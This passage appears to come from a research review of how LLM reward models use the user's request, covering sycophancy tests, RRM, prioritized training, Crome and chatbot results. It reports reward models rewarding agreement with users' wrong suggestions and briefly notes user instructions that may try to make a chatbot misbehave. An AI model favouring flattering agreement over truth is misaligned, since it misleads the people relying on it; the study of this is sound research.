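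*Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) comes closer by distinguishing changes that should affect the score (replacing a custom with one from a different culture) from changes that should not (translating the text or removing the name of the culture). Whether removing the name should leave the score unchanged is debatable, because the name may be the only sign of which customs apply.

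### One standard for every user

A reward model that never reverses its preferences when the request changes applies one standard to every user. Suppose 70% of users want a detailed answer to a question and 30% want a short one. If the model can't distinguish between these users, best-of-N selection picks the detailed answer for all of them, including those who asked for a short one.

Pitis and colleagues found that giving a model the user's profile can help much more for one user than for another. GPT-4 Turbo labelled the same pairs of responses on behalf of five imaginary users. Without a profile, the retrained Mistral model agreed with one user's labels 78% of the time and with another's only 31%. With the profiles, agreement rose to 92% for the first user and 82% for the second.

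On average across the five users, the model agreed with 53% of the labels without a profile and 80% with a ready-made one. It also improved when GPT-4 Turbo wrote the profile from a user's past choices, agreeing with 64% of the labels when the profile was based on two choices and 76% when it was based on 32. The labels are imperfect, though. GPT-4 Turbo itself matched them only 74% of the time when it rated responses one at a time using the profiles.

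### Siding with the user

A reward model can also rely too much on the request, or on the wrong part of it. For example, it may give a response a higher score for agreeing with an opinion the user states. This is one form of sycophancy, which *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) defines as endorsing a user's false belief when the request signals that belief. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) distinguishes this from genuine agreement, in which the user's claim is correct. The response may have the same form in both cases, so a judge has to know whether the claim is true.

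In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on questions about mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. For each model, they kept only the questions on which it gave the right option the highest score. They then added a suggested answer to the user's message. A scorer that ignored the request would still give the right option the highest score, whether the suggestion was right or wrong.

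| Reward model | Sides with a wrong suggestion | Agrees with a right suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Request-blind scorer | 0% | 100% |
| Skywork V2 Qwen3 8B | 24% | 96% |
| Skywork V2 Llama 8B | 31% | 89% |
| Skywork V2 Qwen3 0.6B | 43% | 84% |
| AllenAI Llama 8B | 58% | almost 100% |
| DeBERTa (an older, smaller model) | 63% | 60% |

All five models did worse than a scorer that ignores the request. The AllenAI model shows the clearest sycophancy, because it nearly always accepts a right suggestion and accepts a wrong one more than half the time. The DeBERTa model abandoned the right answer in 40% of cases when the user suggested it, so any suggestion seems to disrupt its judgement. Its 63% is therefore a poor measure of sycophancy.

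Sensitivity to the user's needs doesn't have to bring more sycophancy. Skywork V2 Qwen3 8B was the least likely of the five to accept a wrong suggestion, and it also had the best pair accuracy in *RMGAP*. Only two models were in both studies, though, so this is weak evidence. Reducing sycophancy without reducing useful agreement may be harder. Fein and colleagues tried to remove the part of the models' internal state that represented agreement with the user, but they couldn't reduce agreement with wrong answers without side effects, such as less agreement with right ones.

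Human preference data seem to encourage agreement only slightly. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) used a language model to rate how strongly responses agreed with claims in users' messages. In HH-RLHF, the preferred response agreed more strongly in 35.5% of pairs and less strongly in 24.9%, a difference of 10.6 percentage points. The difference was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, a dataset with annotators from five countries. The difference was often largest when the user was right. But when users made invalid claims about moral or personal matters, it was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and slightly negative in Community Alignment.

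A reward model could learn to reward agreement in general, even from data where most of the agreement is justified. According to the survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), theoretical work suggests that preference training can increase or decrease sycophancy, depending on the bias in the comparisons.

Personal context may make the problem worse. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a user's profile directly before the user's message increased the rate at which 14 chatbots wrongly agreed with users by an average of 7 percentage points. They didn't test reward models this way, but a reward model trained to give profiles more weight might have the same problem, since a profile describes the user's beliefs as well as their needs.

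### Which parts of a request should change the ranking?

*Pressure, What Pressure?* (Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues, 2026) proposes two conditions for chatbots that also make sense for reward models. Pressure independence means that a claim of authority or an insistent tone doesn't change the answer if the evidence stays the same. Evidence responsiveness means that the answer does change when the evidence supports the opposite conclusion. A user who explains how the body processes a drug provides evidence, while one who says that a doctor deserves agreement applies pressure. A chatbot that always gave the same answer would meet the first condition but not the second.

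Neither condition covers changes in the task itself. Suppose a reward model has to choose between two one-word responses, "Canberra" and "Sydney":

| Request | Which should win |
|---|---|
| What is the capital of Australia? | Canberra |
| What is the capital of Australia? I'm sure it's Sydney. | Canberra |
| I'm writing a quiz about capitals. Give me a plausible wrong answer for Australia. | Sydney |

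A scorer that ignores the request and prefers true answers gets the first two right and the third wrong. A sycophantic reward model could get the first and third right and the second wrong. Both have an accuracy of two thirds, so a test needs both requests that should reverse the preference and requests that could lead a model to reverse it wrongly. *RMGAP* has few requests of the second kind, because its requests ask for different styles and its three wordings are meant to be equivalent.

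Some people would say that certain standards, such as honesty, should never depend on the request. Pitis and colleagues borrow a distinction from the economist Amartya Sen, who called a value judgement "basic" if it is supposed to apply under all conceivable circumstances. A rule against deceiving the user could be basic, but a preference for a technical over a simple explanation of why the sky is blue is not, because the better choice depends on the reader. On this view, a reward model should prefer the honest response under every request, and a test that counts every failure to reverse a preference as an error would penalize it unfairly.

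The quiz example fits this view, because "Sydney" deceives nobody when the user has asked for a wrong answer. The same standard of honesty can favor different responses to different requests. A reward model that only preferred true statements would apply a cruder rule than this standard.

It is harder to say how a reward model should treat an instruction to prefer bad responses, like the one from Pitis and colleagues that the Mistral model mostly did not follow. A developer collecting examples of bad answers would want the model to follow it, but in a user's message the same instruction might be an attempt to get the chatbot to misbehave. A scalar reward model receives the instruction as part of one text in either case, so it has to identify who gave the instruction as well as what it means.

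Developers' instructions can also lead a judge to favour sycophantic responses. Bhattacharjee and colleagues searched for desirable-sounding values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, that had this effect. They then trained a small Llama model with judges whose instructions either emphasized or suppressed these values. Emphasizing them led to about 3 percentage points more inappropriate agreement than suppressing them. The judges were following the standard they had been given, but that standard rewarded too much agreement.

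## Training changes and the models that result

Training experiments can also show how much reward models use the request. If a developer changes the training so that a model has to use the request, and the model then judges new responses better, models trained the ordinary way probably underuse it. This inference is reliable only if the change doesn't also help in another way, such as by adding data or weakening a preference for long answers.

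### Borrowed responses

Ordinary preference data compare only responses to the same request. Liu and colleagues add comparisons with responses from other examples, and call the resulting model RRM, for robust reward model. For each request, they pick two other examples at random and borrow the winning and losing responses from both. With the request's own winner and loser, this makes six responses, which form 15 pairs.

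| Pair | Number | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Own winner and own loser | 1 | Original label |
| One own response and one borrowed | 8 | Own response wins |
| Two borrowed responses | 6 | Tie |

Liu and colleagues assume that the losing response to a request is still an acceptable answer, so a response borrowed from another request loses to both the winning and the losing response. When two responses tie, the model should give each a 50% chance of winning.

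A reward model that ignores the request can do no better than chance on the eight comparisons between a request's own response and one borrowed from another request. An answer about vaccines should beat a pasta recipe if the user asked about vaccines and lose to it if the user asked for a recipe, and both cases are equally likely in the expanded data. Using the request therefore improves a reward model's accuracy on these pairs, which it rarely does on ordinary data.

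But a scorer can get the new labels right just by detecting whether an answer is on topic. The scorer from the vaccine example gave on-topic answers 7 points if they were long and 6 if they were short. If it gave off-topic answers 0 points, it would fit all 14 new labels, but it would still prefer the long answer when the user asks for one sentence.

This scorer is also a counterexample to Proposition 3.2 of the paper, which states that training on the expanded data removes the influence of artifacts such as length. The expanded data still includes the original pairs, and if longer responses win most of those, length still helps to predict their labels. In practice, though, a network may more easily learn to give length less weight everywhere than to ignore it only in off-topic responses. The new pairs could therefore reduce length bias without teaching conditional ranking.

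The new pairs also mean more training. Liu and colleagues first trained an ordinary model, which reads both responses at once, on 700,000 pairs. They then ran it on half of the new pairs, 4.9 million, and kept the roughly 1.7 million where its predicted probability was off by at least 0.2. With the original pairs, this made 2.4 million examples. The 4.9 million pairs included about 2.1 million ties, which could account for all the pairs they kept, so the result doesn't show that the ordinary model was bad at detecting relevance.

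### What borrowed responses improve

RRM raised average accuracy on RewardBench from 80.61% to 84.15%. The largest gain was in the Chat Hard section, from 51.5% to 65.6%. That section contains the LLMBar pairs, in which the worse response is often a polished answer to a slightly different request, so training on relevance should help most there.

Mao and colleagues, Lu and colleagues, and Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, later trained their own RRM models to compare with other methods. The table shows how many points RRM gained or lost relative to ordinary training in some of these runs.

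| Study and base model | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, Gemma 2 9B | +14.0 | +5.4 | −4.0 |
| Mao and colleagues, Llama 3 8B | +6 | +8 | +4 |
| Srivastava and colleagues, Gemma 2 9B (scalar) | +10.3 | +3.8 | +3.2 |
| Lu and colleagues, Gemma 2 9B | +4.6 | −8.8 | +8.5 |
| Lu and colleagues, Gemma 2 2B | +2.4 | −14.3 | +13.3 |

RRM's only consistent gain is on Chat Hard, where it improved accuracy by 2 to 14 points in all 13 comparisons in the four papers, across different base models and datasets. This is fairly good evidence that ordinary reward models give too little weight to relevance when a polished answer doesn't address the request. It isn't conclusive, because a model would also do better on these pairs if it just gave less weight to polish.

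The losses on Safety may come from wrong labels. Suppose a request for bomb-making instructions comes with two responses, a preferred refusal and an answer that complies. A refusal borrowed from another dangerous request would suit this one just as well. But RRM's rule labels the dangerous answer as better than the borrowed refusal, because only the dangerous answer came with this request. The harm would depend on how many refusals the data contain. None of these papers tests this explanation, and Lu and colleagues also had to change RRM's treatment of ties to fit a scalar model.

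### Training first on pairs that need the request

Mao and colleagues keep the original pairs but change which of them the model trains on at each step. They choose pairs using the part of the reward gap (the preferred response's score minus the other's) that doesn't depend on the request, which they estimate by rescoring a pair under other requests. When this part is large and positive, the model would favour the preferred response under almost any request.

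At each step, the method computes this value for a batch of pairs and divides them into a low and a high cluster. The cut-off is a moving average over recent batches, since a single batch is noisy. The model trains on the low pairs, and the high pairs return to the pool, where they can be retried a limited number of times. For example, if the model has started to favour long answers, a pair with a long winner might have a value of +2 and one with a short winner −1. Training on the first pair would strengthen the preference for length, so the method trains on the second.

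Mao and colleagues first tried this on a dataset in which the longer response won 80% of the time. For a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, average accuracy on RewardBench rose from 50.6% with ordinary training to 55.8%. The gain came mostly from ordinary chat (78.0% to 86.8%) and Safety (36.4% to 45.1%). Chat Hard accuracy rose only from 29.8% to 31.1%, still far below the 50% expected from guessing. The method seems to have corrected much of the damage from the biased data without making the model much better at rejecting polished answers to the wrong request. Selecting pairs in which the shorter response won also balances the lengths, which could help even if the model used the request no more than before.

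The second dataset was the one with reversed copies of pairs and added instructions about length, which comes closer to a reversal test.

| Training | Average RewardBench accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary, with reversed copies | 46.4% |
| Prioritized, with reversed copies | 51.6% |
| Ordinary, original pairs only | 52.0% |

The method undid the damage from the reversed copies, but the model did no better than one trained without them. Mao and colleagues explain that the method prioritizes the original pairs because the reversed ones are easier to learn. It is therefore unclear whether the model learned to follow the added instruction or mostly avoided learning from the copies.

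Mao and colleagues' plots of sampled pairs favour the first explanation. After prioritized training, both the original and the reversed pairs had mostly positive request-related gaps and little request-free preference, so adding the instruction must often have reversed the model's ranking. But they don't report how often this happened, and a rule tied to two fixed sentences about length is about the simplest kind of conditional ranking.

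The full-size experiment used 300,000 pairs from the dataset that Liu and colleagues had used. The numbers are percent accuracy on RewardBench, averaged over three runs.

| Base model and training | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, ordinary | 50 | 67 | 78 | 72 |
| Llama 3 8B, RRM | 56 | 75 | 82 | 77 |
| Llama 3 8B, prioritized | 59 | 81 | 89 | 82 |
| Mistral 7B, ordinary | 49 | 60 | 69 | 66 |
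| Mistral 7B, RRM | 52 | 65 | 70 | 70 |
| Mistral 7B, prioritized | 56 | 69 | 81 | 75 |

Prioritized training adds no data, so extra data can't explain its gains. Mao and colleagues think it beats RRM because it uses mismatched requests only to measure the model, while RRM trains on artificial mismatches.

But it is unclear whether the gains come from the request-free part. The estimate of that part is a weighted average that includes the gap under the pair's own request, so pairs with a small request-free part will often have a small gap overall. The method may therefore work partly by giving more training to pairs that the model still gets wrong. Selecting pairs by their total gap would test this, but Mao and colleagues compare their method only with ordinary training and RRM. In addition, the largest gains over RRM are in Reasoning, where a wrong step or a bug is often visible without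 the request.

### Rebuilding the request from the response

Lu and colleagues change the training using their decoder, which predicts a representation of the request from the response. The decoder works from the most active features of a language model's internal state, and a lower prediction error means a better match between request and response.

The training data had 20,000 requests with four responses each, three of them from different language models. Responses to the same request share its content but differ in style, so the decoder should learn to ignore style. This seems to have worked fairly well. When Lu and colleagues rewrote preferred responses to be longer or more flattering, the decoder rated the original as the better match in 87.7% of 300 cases, compared with 79.3% for a decoder trained on one response per request.

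The measure failed to tell preferred from rejected responses (48.7%), which suggests that relevance seldom decides which response people prefer. But the measure may be too coarse, since a decoder that recovers the topic could easily miss a word limit. A decoder that used the full internal state instead of the most active features agreed with people 60% of the time.

To train the reward model, Lu and colleagues add the errors $s$ to the usual loss:

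$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l) + k\,(s_w - s_l)\big).$$

If the preferred response is the better match, $s_w - s_l$ is negative, and the model needs a larger reward gap to reach the same loss. If it is the worse match, a smaller gap is enough.

The published settings make this term very large. For the 9-billion-parameter model, $k$ is 64,000, so a difference in error of 0.001 shifts the gap by 64 points, while a gap of 3 points already means a 95% probability. While the term is active, the model therefore trains at full strength on pairs whose winner is the better match and hardly at all on most of the others. The method may work mainly by filtering the data, which would make it closer to prioritized training than it appears from the formula.

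Refusals are a problem for this approach because the decoder tends to rate them as a poor match even when refusing is right. Lu and colleagues switch off the extra term for the roughly 7% of pairs where the preferred response is a much worse match than the other. The 2-billion-parameter model's Safety accuracy was 65.7% when the threshold for switching the term off was so high that it was almost always on. Accuracy was 79.1% with the better threshold, still below the 83.2% from ordinary training. Lu and colleagues list this conflict with refusals among the method's limitations.

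The method raised the larger model's RewardBench accuracy from 83.22% to 86.83%, compared with 85.93% for RRM. For the smaller model, RRM scored higher, with 75.5% against the method's 74.5%.

Lu and colleagues also tested relevance by making two longer versions of each response, one of which drifted slightly off topic. The ordinary 9-billion-parameter model preferred the on-topic version 50.0% of the time, no better than chance, and the model with the changed training preferred it 64.2% of the time. The change therefore partly fixed the ordinary model's inability to detect mild drift, at least when both versions were long and fluent. The retrained model also chose long and short versions of the same content nearly equally often, whereas the ordinary model had favoured one of the two about three quarters of the time.

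### Relevance without conditional ranking

*Small Reward Models via Backward Inference* (Wang, Brahman and colleagues, 2026) takes the same idea further by using no trained reward model. A language model predicts the request from the response alone, and the reward is the word overlap between the predicted and actual requests. This reward depends on the request by design, so it is useful for testing how well relevance alone works as a reward.

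Wang and colleagues tested the new method with 13 small language models on *RewardBench 2*, where guessing scores 25%. On the Focus subset, in which the bad responses answer altered versions of the request, the method averaged 59.6% accuracy. The same models acting as ordinary judges scored 27.3% with the best of three ways of asking them. But on Precise Instruction Following, in which all four responses are on topic and only one satisfies a constraint, the new method scored 23.3%, slightly below chance.

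This is probably the clearest demonstration that a reward can depend heavily on the request and still fail at conditional ranking. The failure isn't surprising, because if a user asks for the origin of the word "politics" in an answer without the letter u, responses with and without the letter would lead to nearly the same guess. Wang and colleagues also left out the Safety items, because the right response to those is a refusal.

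Mao and colleagues suggest that generative judges might use the request more than scalar models do, because a judge treats the request and both responses as a single task, but they didn't test this. The small judges were close to chance on Focus even though their instructions included the request. In *RMGAP*, much larger judges did about as well as the best scalar model. Neither result isolates the effect of reasoning before scoring, which would require comparing the same judge with and without that reasoning on a reversal test.

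### Better and worse versions of an answer

Crome, a method from Srivastava and colleagues, trains a reward model on two kinds of answer pairs. For the first kind, a language model lists qualities that matter for a request, such as accuracy or relevance, and rewrites an answer to be better or worse in one of them. The reward model learns to prefer the better version. The second kind puts two answers under an unrelated request and labels them a tie.

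A 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model that compares two responses at once averaged 81.2% accuracy on RewardBench with ordinary training, 82.5% with RRM and 87.8% with Crome. Most of Crome's advantage over RRM came from the Safety and Reasoning categories. On Chat Hard, Crome did worse than RRM in three of six comparisons. Crome's training data has no pairs in which an on-topic response beats one borrowed from another request, so this result fits the idea that such pairs help on Chat Hard.

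Srivastava and colleagues also tried other sources of ties. Every version with ties did better than the version with only the rewritten answers. The version that did best on reWordBench, which tests changes that shouldn't matter, kept the request the same and used ties between answers with similar content that were written differently. Part of the benefit of ties therefore doesn't come from pairing a response with another request.

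One result does concern a choice that should depend on the request, namely whether to refuse it. When Srivastava and colleagues used Crome for best-of-N selection on a safety benchmark, the selected responses complied with harmful requests less often than those selected by the other reward models, but refused harmless requests at a similar rate. A general preference for refusals would have increased refusals of harmless requests too. But a harmful answer usually reveals that the request was harmful, so Crome could have produced this result just by recognizing dangerous content better.

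### Effects on trained chatbots

Several of these papers also used the reward models to train chatbots or select their answers. The table shows win rates against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval 2, in percent. The length-controlled rate is statistically adjusted to remove the influence of response length on the judge. ODIN is an earlier method that separates length from the rest of the score and doesn't show the reward model any new combinations of requests and responses.

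| Study and use | Reward model | Length-controlled | Unadjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, DPO training | Ordinary | 33.5 | 41.1 |
| | ODIN | 48.3 | 37.1 |
| | RRM | 52.5 | 43.3 |
| Liu and colleagues, best of 64 | Ordinary | 40.5 | 57.6 |
| | RRM | 62.8 | 63.0 |
| Mao and colleagues, DPO training | Ordinary | 30.5 | 38.8 |
| | RRM | 39.5 | 40.9 |
| | Prioritized | 40.6 | 42.3 |
| Lu and colleagues, best of 8 | Ordinary | 48.3 | 41.0 |
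| | With decoder error | 49.9 | 41.0 |

With RRM, the length-controlled win rate after DPO training rose from 33.46% to 52.49%, while the unadjusted rate rose by only 2.2 points. Average response length fell from 2,416 to 1,723 characters, so the new chatbot won slightly more often with much shorter answers. This is an improvement, but it seems to come mostly from reduced length bias, since ODIN, which targets only length, achieved 78% of the length-controlled gain.

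RRM does seem to add something beyond this. Its unadjusted win rate was 6 points higher than ODIN's, and its win rate in best-of-64 selection was 5 points higher than the ordinary model's. On MT-Bench, a set of two-turn conversations, ODIN scored slightly higher than RRM (8.39 against 8.31 out of 10), and both scored well above the ordinary model (7.27).

Better relevance detection can explain little of the improvement. In the DPO experiments, the language model wrote five responses to each request, and the reward model picked the best and the worst for training. Nearly all of these responses were presumably on topic, so a bonus for relevance would mostly cancel out. More likely, borrowed responses weaken the influence of features such as length. Before Liu and colleagues added them, the preferred response was longer in about 60% of training pairs, and the expanded data were much more balanced.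 Leaving out the ties made little difference (51.7% instead of 52.5%), so comparisons between a request's own response and a borrowed one seem to be enough.

In another experiment, 10% of the preferred responses in training had the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" added to them. RRM selected answers with this phrase less often than the ordinary model did. RRM thus again relied less on a feature of the response alone, which helps any reward model, whether or not it adapts its ranking to the user's instructions.

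Lu and colleagues' method improved RewardBench accuracy by 3.6 points but barely changed the selected answers. A gain on a benchmark therefore doesn't guarantee better answers in use. Improvements in chatbots are also weak evidence about whether reward models use the request, since Singhal and colleagues got similar improvements from a formula based only on length.

### Training on reversed preferences

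Of these methods, only Mao and colleagues' experiment with added instructions trains a model to reverse its ranking of two on-topic responses. Pitis and colleagues train for this directly, with over 20,000 examples in which the same two responses appear under contexts that call for opposite preferences. If both responses fit the user's basic request, a model can't rank them correctly in both contexts by detecting relevance.

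The retrained Mistral model's most convincing result is on Multifaceted Bench, which other researchers built, so the model can't have learned the dataset's quirks. Its accuracy rose 11 points with the system instructions but stayed near chance without them. If the model had merely become less biased towards length or better at judging general quality, its accuracy without the instructions should have risen too. The gain is therefore strong evidence that the original model underused the instructions.

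Mao and colleagues' small model did badly after ordinary training on reversed pairs, but this doesn't necessarily conflict with Pitis and colleagues' result. Pitis and colleagues used a model seven times as large and contexts describing many different needs, while Mao and colleagues used two fixed instructions about length. The two studies also measured different things. A model could learn to reverse its preferences when asked for a short answer and still do worse on RewardBench, which contains few requests of that kind.

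The papers that introduced RRM, prioritized training and Crome rely mainly on benchmarks that show each pair of responses under one request. *RMGAP* and similar tests could show whether these methods improve conditional ranking. *Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026), which concerns reward models for individual users, includes a stricter check. The model sees a user's earlier choices and predicts which of two new responses the user would prefer. The researchers then swap the winner and loser in some of the earlier choices. They keep only cases in which the model was right at first and the altered history clearly implies the opposite preference. A model that ignores the history would get every altered case wrong, and matching topics or vocabulary wouldn't help, because the swap doesn't change any of the texts.
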